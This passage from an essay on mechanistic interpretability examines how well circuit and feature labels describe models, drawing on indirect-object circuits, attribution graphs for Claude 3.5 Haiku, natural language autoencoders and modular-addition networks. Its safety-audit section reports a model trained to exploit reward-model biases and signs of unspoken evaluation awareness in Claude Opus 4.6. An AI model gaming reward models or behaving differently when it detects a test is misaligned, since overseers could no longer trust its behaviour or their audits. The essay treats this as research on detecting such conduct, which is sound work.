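or 73 per cent of cases. Ten such steps would bring this down to 35 per cent. If three units instead do the same job side by side and the majority decides, the circuit is right when all three are right or exactly one is wrong:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

That is 97 per cent, better than any of the units.

The indirect-object circuit is wired both in series and in parallel, with three main steps and several heads at each. If each step were a majority vote of three units, each independently right 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain would be right in about 92 per cent of cases ($0.972^3$). A 10 per cent mismatch between unit and label could therefore be harmless in one circuit and serious in another, depending on the wiring.

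The weak assumption is that the units fail independently. If the three voting units all fail on the same inputs, the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time and the extra units add nothing. In the real circuit, all the name movers depend on the same signal from the S-inhibition heads, so a wrong signal makes them all err together. Senthil Kumar removed pairs of connections from condensed circuits in 48 runs, and every circuit contained pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects. Heads also add numbers of different sizes rather than casting equal votes, so one large error can outweigh two small correct contributions. We can't infer how well the circuit works from its labels' scores alone, and a circuit that works well is weak evidence for any one label in it.

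### Jobs that belong to groups of heads

In a more recent circuit, multiple heads share almost every job. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that list sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a sentence the model has to label. The paper covers three models of three to four billion parameters but mostly describes Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads.

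In this account, about twenty "writers" store the class of each sentence at the position of its label. About ninety "readers" compare the new sentence with the stored classes and collect the matching label, and "copiers" in the last layers pass it on to the output. A signal that some label has occurred more than once activates the readers. About two dozen "brakes" suppress whichever label came last, because the model would otherwise be biased toward it.

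Gao and Gao measure performance by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Removing any one reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Removing six named writers together, however, had no more effect than removing six random heads. "Writer" is a reasonable name for what the whole group does, but this test doesn't support applying it to those six heads rather than to others.

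No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. That would explain the large groups if the readers were interchangeable. To test whether they are, Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four. This recovered about half of the loss on prompts with rare words as labels, and hardly any of it on prompts with symbols as labels. The seventeen evidently carry something that the three lack, so the readers are not fully interchangeable.

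Gao and Gao also tested the connections shown in their diagram. In Qwen3-4B, only a quarter to a third of the readers' effect passes through the copiers. The rest goes through MLPs or straight to the output. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking the later layers removed none of the effect, so the step from readers to copiers appears to be missing in that model.

They then kept the values of only the named heads at the last position of the prompt and replaced every other head's value there with its value from a different prompt with the same pair of labels. The table shows the margins calculated from the changes they report.

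| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, symbols as labels | Margin, rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60 per cent of the margin, but the figures in the table come to 49 per cent for symbols and 59 per cent for rare words. Either way, the named heads do far better than random ones. The test starts from intact activations at all earlier positions, so it checks how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

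The set of 189 heads does more than twice as well as the intact model. The omitted heads mostly lower the model's confidence at this point, so removing them raises it. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is fair if "complete" means that nothing needed for the right answer is missing. But faithfulness in Wang and colleagues' sense means staying close to the intact model, and on symbols the 189 heads miss that model's margin by 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the smaller set. The larger circuit is therefore worse than the smaller one for predicting how sure Qwen3-4B is of an answer.

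### One circuit, several scores

Before this test, Gao and Gao had tried replacing each removed head's output with its average over ordinary text. With rare words as labels, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79 with the named heads kept, −0.83 with a random set kept, and −0.82 with none kept, so keeping the named heads was barely better than keeping none. They attribute the result to the averages, which differ so much from the heads' normal outputs on these prompts that the last layers receive activations unlike any they normally process. They also report that their first version of the successful test mixed prompts with different label pairs, and that this mistake alone moved results by up to 1, almost as much as the intact model's margin.

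Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already examined the problem for several published circuits, including the indirect-object one, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They found that faithfulness scores change with details that researchers often treat as minor, such as whether the experimenter removes whole heads or only connections between them, and whether the removed values are replaced with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. In their view, a score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation determines what the circuit has to do. In the indirect-object task, the averages used by Wang and colleagues already contain the information that a name comes next, but if everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the circuit has to supply that information itself.

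The choice of replacement values also affects which circuit a researcher finds. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran an automatic search that deletes connections as long as the output changes little. The search left an average of 353 connections for the indirect-object task when the replacement values came from other prompts. It left 2,195 when the values were zeros and the tolerance was the same, and these larger circuits were slightly less accurate.

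Faithfulness scores can differ between ablations without being arbitrary, because each ablation measures something different. Ablations that use replacement values from closely matched prompts usually measure what researchers care about. But "87 per cent faithful" is incomplete without the ablation and, preferably, the score of a random set of heads under the same ablation. The comparison with random heads showed that the test with ordinary text could not rank circuits at all.

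### Many circuits for one task

Even when the ablation method is held constant, more than one circuit may perform the same task. Chen and colleagues looked for circuits in GPT-2 that can do the indirect-object task alone, with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both choose the right name every time. They share only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those in either circuit, which is about twice what two random sets of these sizes would share. Over twenty searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

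Chen and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all present in normal operation. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, roughly the level of guessing, even though more than nine tenths of the second circuit remained. The second circuit had done the task perfectly alone, so if the two normally worked in parallel, it should have kept accuracy high. The few connections they share may be essential to both, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is disabled. In the latter case, the second circuit shows that the model's weights can support this mechanism, but not that the model normally uses it.

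Their smallest circuit raises the same doubt. Its three connections run from the input to the first MLP, then to one head in layer 10, then to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. If both papers number heads the same way, this head is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the score of names they attend to. With its other inputs set to zero, the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. If the sentence names John twice and Mary once, the head would lower John's score more, and the circuit would pick Mary. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the accuracy without any duplicate detection or inhibition. When a subgraph is picked from an enormous number of candidates and only has to choose between two names, high accuracy is easy to reach.

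In a small network, researchers can count the candidate explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduce its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label the neurons with logical operations that fit their activations, and found about 536 on average.

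The labels can conflict because there are several ways to compute XOR. One is "A or B, but not both", which needs a unit for "both". Another is "A without B, or B without A", which needs a unit for "A without B". Both methods always give the same answer. Méloux and colleagues also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found locations in the network where each passed perfectly. They argue that mechanistic explanations are non-identifiable under the usual criteria, a statistical term meaning that the available data can't determine them.

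Few explanations can be ruled out when a network has only four possible inputs, apart from some noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of valid explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four operations. Larger networks had more valid explanations. Language models are much larger and receive far more varied inputs, and nobody knows which effect dominates in them.

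How much the result matters for a name depends on what the name is used for. A researcher who only wants to predict or control behaviour can use any explanation that passes the tests, and Méloux and colleagues regard this as a defensible position. After finding a second circuit, researchers can still say that the first can do the task, but they need further evidence to say that the model does it that way. They also need further evidence to say that a neuron means *both* if "A without B" fits equally well.

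### Descriptions that predict mistakes

Circuit descriptions are best supported when they correctly predict behaviour that researchers did not use to derive them. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so the model should make more errors when both names do. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on the original prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4 per cent of the time, so the added length was not the cause.

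Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their analysis does not cover. The description correctly predicted that the model would fail on these sentences, but not everything that happens inside the model when it does.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks are about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

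One task is to decide whether a list in Python code should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. In the circuit, some units detect opening brackets. An attention head averages their signals over the preceding text, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Adding text without opening brackets lowers the average, so this description implies that the model will mistakenly write only one closing bracket when a nested list is long enough. The model made this mistake when researchers tested it.

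"Averages the bracket signals" describes this circuit better than the more natural name, "counts nesting depth". The two descriptions are equally simple, but "counts nesting depth" is wrong for long lists, and the averaging explains when it fails. The circuit comes from a weight-sparse model, and such models need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability. The result therefore shows that a network can have parts that fit short descriptions, but not that the networks people use have them.

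## Named features in large deployed models

Unlike weight-sparse models, which researchers build to study, Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. The company's researchers published circuits for it in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the named parts that contributed to one output on one prompt. The diagram simplifies the model in several ways.

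### From the model to the diagram

The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the activations at one layer and helps predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. They then substitute the latents for the MLPs to get a replacement model. For a small research model with 18 layers, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. This test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on easier tokens is probably higher. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million latents but is less accurate, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent compared with 11.5 per cent for the small model's.

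To match the original model more closely, the researchers build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error node equal to the gap between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the original model's values for that prompt. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly, but this is no evidence that the latents are right, because the error nodes would make up the difference even if the transcoder were useless.

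A more informative figure is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces through latents back to the words of the prompt. In one example, where the small model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", this share is 61 per cent. The rest starts at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

With attention and normalisation fixed, the value of latent $t$ before its threshold is a plain sum:

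$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph. The drawback is that the graph cannot show why an attention head attends where it does. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku's prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the induction step that picks out that word.

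Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence. The table shows the effect of this pruning on one graph, for a prompt where the small model completes an acronym. Completeness is the share of the input to the most important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
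| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

People then label the remaining latents, partly because Ameisen and colleagues found human labels more reliable than those from their automatic system. People also group latents under a single name. In another acronym prompt, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings, but only the initial D matters for the acronym, so they become one group. A group for "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" is looser and includes polysemantic latents, one of which fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

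The published diagrams show only the groups that the researchers found most interesting. They omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as latents that indicate a prompt is about maths. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour a diagram explains, so the diagrams have no faithfulness score like the one for the indirect-object circuit.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from that quarter. They could not trace what led Haiku to refuse a malware request with scrambled spelling, for example, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

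### The latents behind "Texas"

In one of the successes, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might first represent Texas and then look up its capital. The diagram shows both. "Dallas" activates a group named "Texas", which, together with a group named "say a capital", promotes "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin".

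At least one latent in the "Texas" group is narrower than its name, firing on text about law and government in Texas. "Texas" must have low precision as a prediction of when this latent fires, since most mentions of Texas have nothing to do with law. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the legal side of the latent is not especially relevant to this prompt, though it might matter in others. One could doubt this, because a question about a state's capital is close to a question about its government. But the explanation of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin only requires that the group indicate Texas rather than another state.

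The researchers tested this with a swap. They found the corresponding "California" group in a prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the "Texas" group in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" group in its place. Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results. This is good evidence that the group as a whole represents the state. It is much weaker evidence about the individual latents, since one that contributed nothing would have been swapped along with the rest.

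The same name can also cover different latents on different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew nearly the same diagram for all three, with shared groups for the ideas of opposite and size. Of the 27 latents in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The claim that the model uses shared, multilingual parts still holds, but the diagrams look more alike than the graphs they summarize.

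In a harder test of generality, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". No single latent was active on all twelve. The label "say *during*" therefore describes a group of latents, and a researcher who applied it to just one would overstate how often that latent fires. They also found that individual latents became more specific as the transcoder grew, much as first-letter latents split and absorb one another in larger autoencoders. A larger dictionary of latents captures more of the model, but researchers have to do more grouping by hand.

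### Addition, where every input can be checked

Arithmetic allows a much stricter check of labels. There are only 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot a latent's activation on all of them. To compute 36 + 59, Haiku appears to do two calculations in parallel. One combines the numbers' rough sizes to get "about 92". The other uses a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to get "ends in 5", and the two results together give 95.

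Before making these plots, the team had labelled the latents from ordinary text and made many mistakes. For example, one latent responds only to the last digits 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, but they thought it stood for "the sum ends in 5". This is an easy mistake because the next number in the text does end in 5. Ten combinations of last digits give such a sum, including 7 + 8 and 2 + 3, so the wrong label would have a precision of about 0.2 on the full set of sums.

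The structure of the network can rule out some labels before anyone looks at the data. Suppose a latent reads the two numbers directly, so that its value before the threshold is $f(x) + g(y)$. Then

$$[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]$$

If the latent fires on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. The latent therefore also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so "the sum is 5" cannot be an accurate name. The model needs an intermediate step, which the latent for 6 and 9 provides. That latent's name is probably inexact too, because by the same argument a latent that fires on 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also fire on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9.

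The best evidence for the corrected label comes from text that isn't an arithmetic exercise. The latent also fires in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The year of each volume is its number plus 1959, so this is again a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the latent with one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, as the labels imply. The label therefore passes both an observational test, on text that nobody chose to suit it, and a causal one.

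Suppressing parts of the addition circuit gave more mixed results. Without the latents for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 to 36 + 59, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By that explanation, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against drawing much from the particular digits. The diagram correctly predicts that the last digit will be wrong and the tens digit will stay correct, but not which wrong digit will appear.

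### What these interventions can confirm

Researchers intervene in the original model to test whether the replacement model describes it accurately, but some of the predicted effects are almost certain to appear. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the attention weights stay fixed and latent A has a direct arrow to latent B, suppressing A lowers B by simple arithmetic. The informative effects are those after B, in later latents and in the model's answer.

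The experimental settings also favor the diagram. The researchers usually change a whole group of latents at once and report the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Setting latents to zero often changes too little, so the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their original value. To make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, they had to activate the "synonym" group at six times its natural strength, though the answer began to change at about four times. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture the mechanisms only incompletely. The need to overcompensate would also be consistent with the group being only a minor part of the mechanism.

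They made two broader comparisons on the small model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph predicts. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which latents affect which. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, and the discrepancies grew over further layers, so a short chain of arrows is easier to trust than a long one.

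Cross-layer transcoders shorten chains of latents, which is a large part of their appeal, but this can hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, show a path of seven "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses this path into latents in the first layer. The ordinary transcoders also show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph does not. If the original model contains this loop, every latent in the cross-layer graph could be named correctly and the graph could still be wrong about how the latents interact.

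### The right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where this kind of error is certain because the original mechanism is known. The original is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A ReLU layer treats each number separately, leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on inputs that were mostly zeros with a few random values, it easily learned to use one latent for each ReLU.

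He then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra latent for it, which contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. This latent fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. The latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer fired on it. The reason is the penalty on activity, since the true mechanism needs three active latents for this input and the new one needs only one. Feature absorption saves active latents in much the same way.

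The outputs are still right, but the explanation is wrong. For illustration, suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. At $p$, the latent correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three places. If the first number is then raised from 1 to 1.1, the original layer changes only its first output, while the latent raises all three by 0.1. An intervention would expose this error, but a test that only compared outputs on the training data would not.

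A researcher who saw this latent would naturally label it "the input $p$" and conclude that the layer had memorised $p$. The label would predict the latent's activity very well, but the conclusion about the layer would be false. Real training data contains many repeated passages, so a latent for a famous quotation might reflect memorisation by the language model or only by the transcoder. Olah notes that models very likely do memorise some inputs, in which case such latents correctly represent what the model does.

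One possible repair is to compare the layers' Jacobians, which record how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Adding a penalty on the difference,

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert^2$$

removed the memorising latent in the toy model, although some of the others remained slightly off. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and does not show how often the problem occurs in language models. He also points out a limit on how far a transcoder can stray, since it has to reproduce the model's activations after every layer and not only at the end. A few wrong latents are therefore more likely than an entirely different algorithm.

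### One curve or many latents

Olah distinguishes unfaithful mechanisms from a less serious problem, in which the latents are accurate but needlessly complicated. Many separate latents can closely approximate what is really one continuous shape. A study of Haiku published two months later seems to describe such a case.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute the length of the current line. The researchers found a family of latents that respond to different character counts. They compared these latents to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular place. They also found that the activations for all the counts lie along a curve in a low-dimensional space, and that the latents divide this curve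 into sections.

A simple invented version shows how both descriptions can fit. Let the latents have peaks at 20, 40, 60 characters and so on, and let each one fall off evenly on both sides:

$$a_i(c) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|c - c_i|}{20}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the number of characters and $c_i$ is the latent's peak. At 47 characters, the latent for 40 has a value of 0.65 and the latent for 60 has a value of 0.35. The average of the peaks, weighted by these values, is 0.65 × 40 + 0.35 × 60 = 47, so the family encodes the exact count even though 47 isn't in any latent's label. On the strict reading, "60 characters" is still a bad name for a unit that fires at 47.

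The activity is consistent with both descriptions. The list of latents is convenient for saying which parts were active on a given line. The curve better explains what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues report that attention heads "twist" the curves, an operation on the whole shape that would take many separate arrows to describe. The descriptions also suggest different results from interventions. If the latents were independent detectors, removing one should remove one count and leave the rest of the mechanism intact, whereas if they are sections of a curve, removing one moves the activations off the curve, to values that later layers may never normally receive.

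Claims about the number of detectors are the most likely to be wrong. As with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, that number may depend on the dictionary, so "Haiku has a 40-character detector" is partly a claim about the transcoder. The claim that Haiku represents the length of the current line holds however many detectors there are.

Such latents are also hard to label automatically. The texts that activate a "40-character" latent most strongly may have no words or topic in common, and a labeller would have to count characters to see what they share. Sinii and Balagansky (*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models and compared position-tracking latents with their automatic labels to show where the labels fail. They also found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

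### Descriptions in whole sentences

Another approach drops the fixed dictionary and translates activations directly into prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders for this purpose in 2026, and Munigety summarises how they work. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing

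$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2$$

According to Munigety, the descriptions preserve 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations of large models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6. A sentence can express combinations that no single latent represents, and readers don't have to guess its meaning from a list of top-activating texts.

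But the descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the input, and the rate of such claims does not fall as training continues. The training objective helps explain this, since it rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. For example, a description might mention a restaurant in Paris when the input is about a bakery in Lyon. If the two produce similar activations, the reconstructor may still do well. A good reconstruction score is therefore evidence that the description carries information about the activation, but not that each statement in it is correct.

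Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text are more often right than specific ones, and that claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Munigety also reports both patterns. In the description of the bakery, "food" is therefore more likely to be right than "Paris", especially if the descriptions of several tokens in a row mention food.

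### Named units in safety audits

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used natural language autoencoders in an audit of the model. Munigety reports that they found unspoken evaluation awareness, meaning signs in the activations that the model was representing its situation as a test, although its answers never mentioned this. "This looks like a test" is a claim about the general theme, which is the more reliable kind. It would be stronger still if it recurred across tokens. To show that the awareness affects behaviour, an auditor would also have to change the activation and see the model's behaviour change.

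An earlier audit by Lindsey and colleagues relied on labelled latents and included such a check. They studied a model deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it did not belong. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When the researchers steered against latents they had labelled as representing reward-model biases, the answer changed to "vegetables".

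The latents were also active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whether or not a bias was relevant. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that training had tied the idea of the biases to the assistant's character. But most conversations never touch on the biases, so a label about them is a poor match for latents that are always active. Training could instead have given the latents a second function, marking the assistant's turn in any conversation. The soup test shows that the latents influence the answer, but it would give the same result if they only promoted chocolate. If the broad label is right, lowering the same latents should also weaken biased habits unrelated to chocolate.

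In the graph for the soup question, the route through the bias latents was weak. Most of the support for "chocolate" came from latents about other recipe topics, such as herbs, that had acquired direct connections to the word. So the bias latents could change the answer without being its main cause, and an auditor who watched only those latents would have missed most of the mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues think that audits using their method may sometimes catch a problem by luck, but that finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance of missing the relevant computation. An inactive "deception" latent would be even weaker evidence if it tracked only the topic of deception.

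## Small networks where the gap can be calculated

A network that adds two whole numbers below 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs. Researchers can run all of them, so they won't miss a unit's rare second function, as they might in InceptionV1 or Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also know the mathematics of the task, so they can write down an ideal version of the network and calculate how far the trained weights are from it.

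### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the possible sums in addition modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112. The network first memorised these sums and became accurate on the rest only much later in training.

According to their account, the final network places numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds their angles. It turns each number $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. It then combines the two numbers as the standard trigonometric identities prescribe:

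$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which is highest when $c$ is right.

For example, on a clock with 12 numbers, each number is worth 30 degrees, and 9 + 5 should give 2. The 9 is at 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and the 5 is at 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore gets a score of 1, while 1 and 3 each get 0.87 and 8 gets −1.

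With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answers. The trained network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Under this account, each of the 512 neurons should work at one frequency, and its activation should be a mixture of sines, cosines and products of two of them. The output weights then combine neurons with the same frequency, leaving only the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, so no single neuron has to output the sum. The table shows how much of the real activity the ideal forms account for.

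| Part of the network | Ideal form | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | Mixture at one frequency | Over 85% for 433 of 512 neurons |
| Ten combinations of neurons that the output weights read | Cosine or sine of $w(a+b)$ | 93–98% |
| Final scores | Weighted sum of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ | 95% |

The researchers then replaced parts of the network with their ideal forms, or removed whatever the ideal form leaves out.

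| Change to the network | Loss (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their ideal mixtures | 2.5 |
| Keep only the ten combinations | 1.2 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.72 |
| Keep only the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$ in the neurons | 0.55 |
| Replace the final scores with the formula | 0.47 |

Most of these changes improve the network. Removing only the ten combinations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

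The improvements have no practical importance, because a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means that the network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. But they show that the activity the formula omits does nothing to produce the right answer. The rotation account is therefore a good idealisation as well as an approximation with a known error. Predicting the network's slight variations in confidence would still require the omitted activity.

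### The same circle, used differently

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that one with ordinary attention used it. In another network, they fixed the attention weights so that attention could not help to multiply the inputs. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but its scores followed a different formula:

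$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

They call its algorithm the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which answer's "slice" the midpoint lies in. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-number clock, 9 and 5 are 120 degrees apart, so their midpoint is halfway between the centre and the edge, and the right answer, 2, scores 0.5. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. The Clock gives the answer 2 a score of 1 in both cases.

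The Pizza network makes up for this weakness by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle and 91.4 per cent when they left it with three.

*The Clock and the Pizza* isolated each of the main circles in the Pizza network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza might have accepted 75 per cent as a reasonable match with some noise, and wrongly concluded that the network uses the Clock. High explained variance is therefore much more convincing when someone has also tested a serious alternative.

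Another test separates the two algorithms more directly. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint of the two numbers' positions, so the same small shift in either position has the same effect on the scores. The two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network.

Many of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular arrangements. Some of the rest arrange numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. They varied the networks' design on purpose, so these shares don't show how common each solution is in ordinary training. Some of the circular networks may be hybrids, using the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

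*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm for the task. It also notes that the number of frequencies varies with the network's design. Simple networks without attention had used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and transformers far fewer. A description that covers every variant may well be true, but it can't predict details that differ between them, such as the Pizza algorithm's trouble with 10 + 4.

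### Two accounts of shuffling

A harder task led to a sharper disagreement. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as one of those 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to output the combination of two shuffles.

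In their account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square grid of numbers. It multiplies the two matrices and picks the shuffle whose matrix best matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the one Nanda and colleagues found.

In the network they studied most closely, 119 of the 128 neurons work with one set of four-by-four matrices. The product of the two input shuffles accounts for only 11.3 per cent of these neurons' variance. Another 76.7 per cent reflects one shuffle or the other alone, and about 12 per cent is unexplained. Removing the product raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while removing the other components left it unchanged. The label "product of the two shuffles" would therefore predict these neurons' activations poorly, even though it describes the only part of their activity that the network uses.

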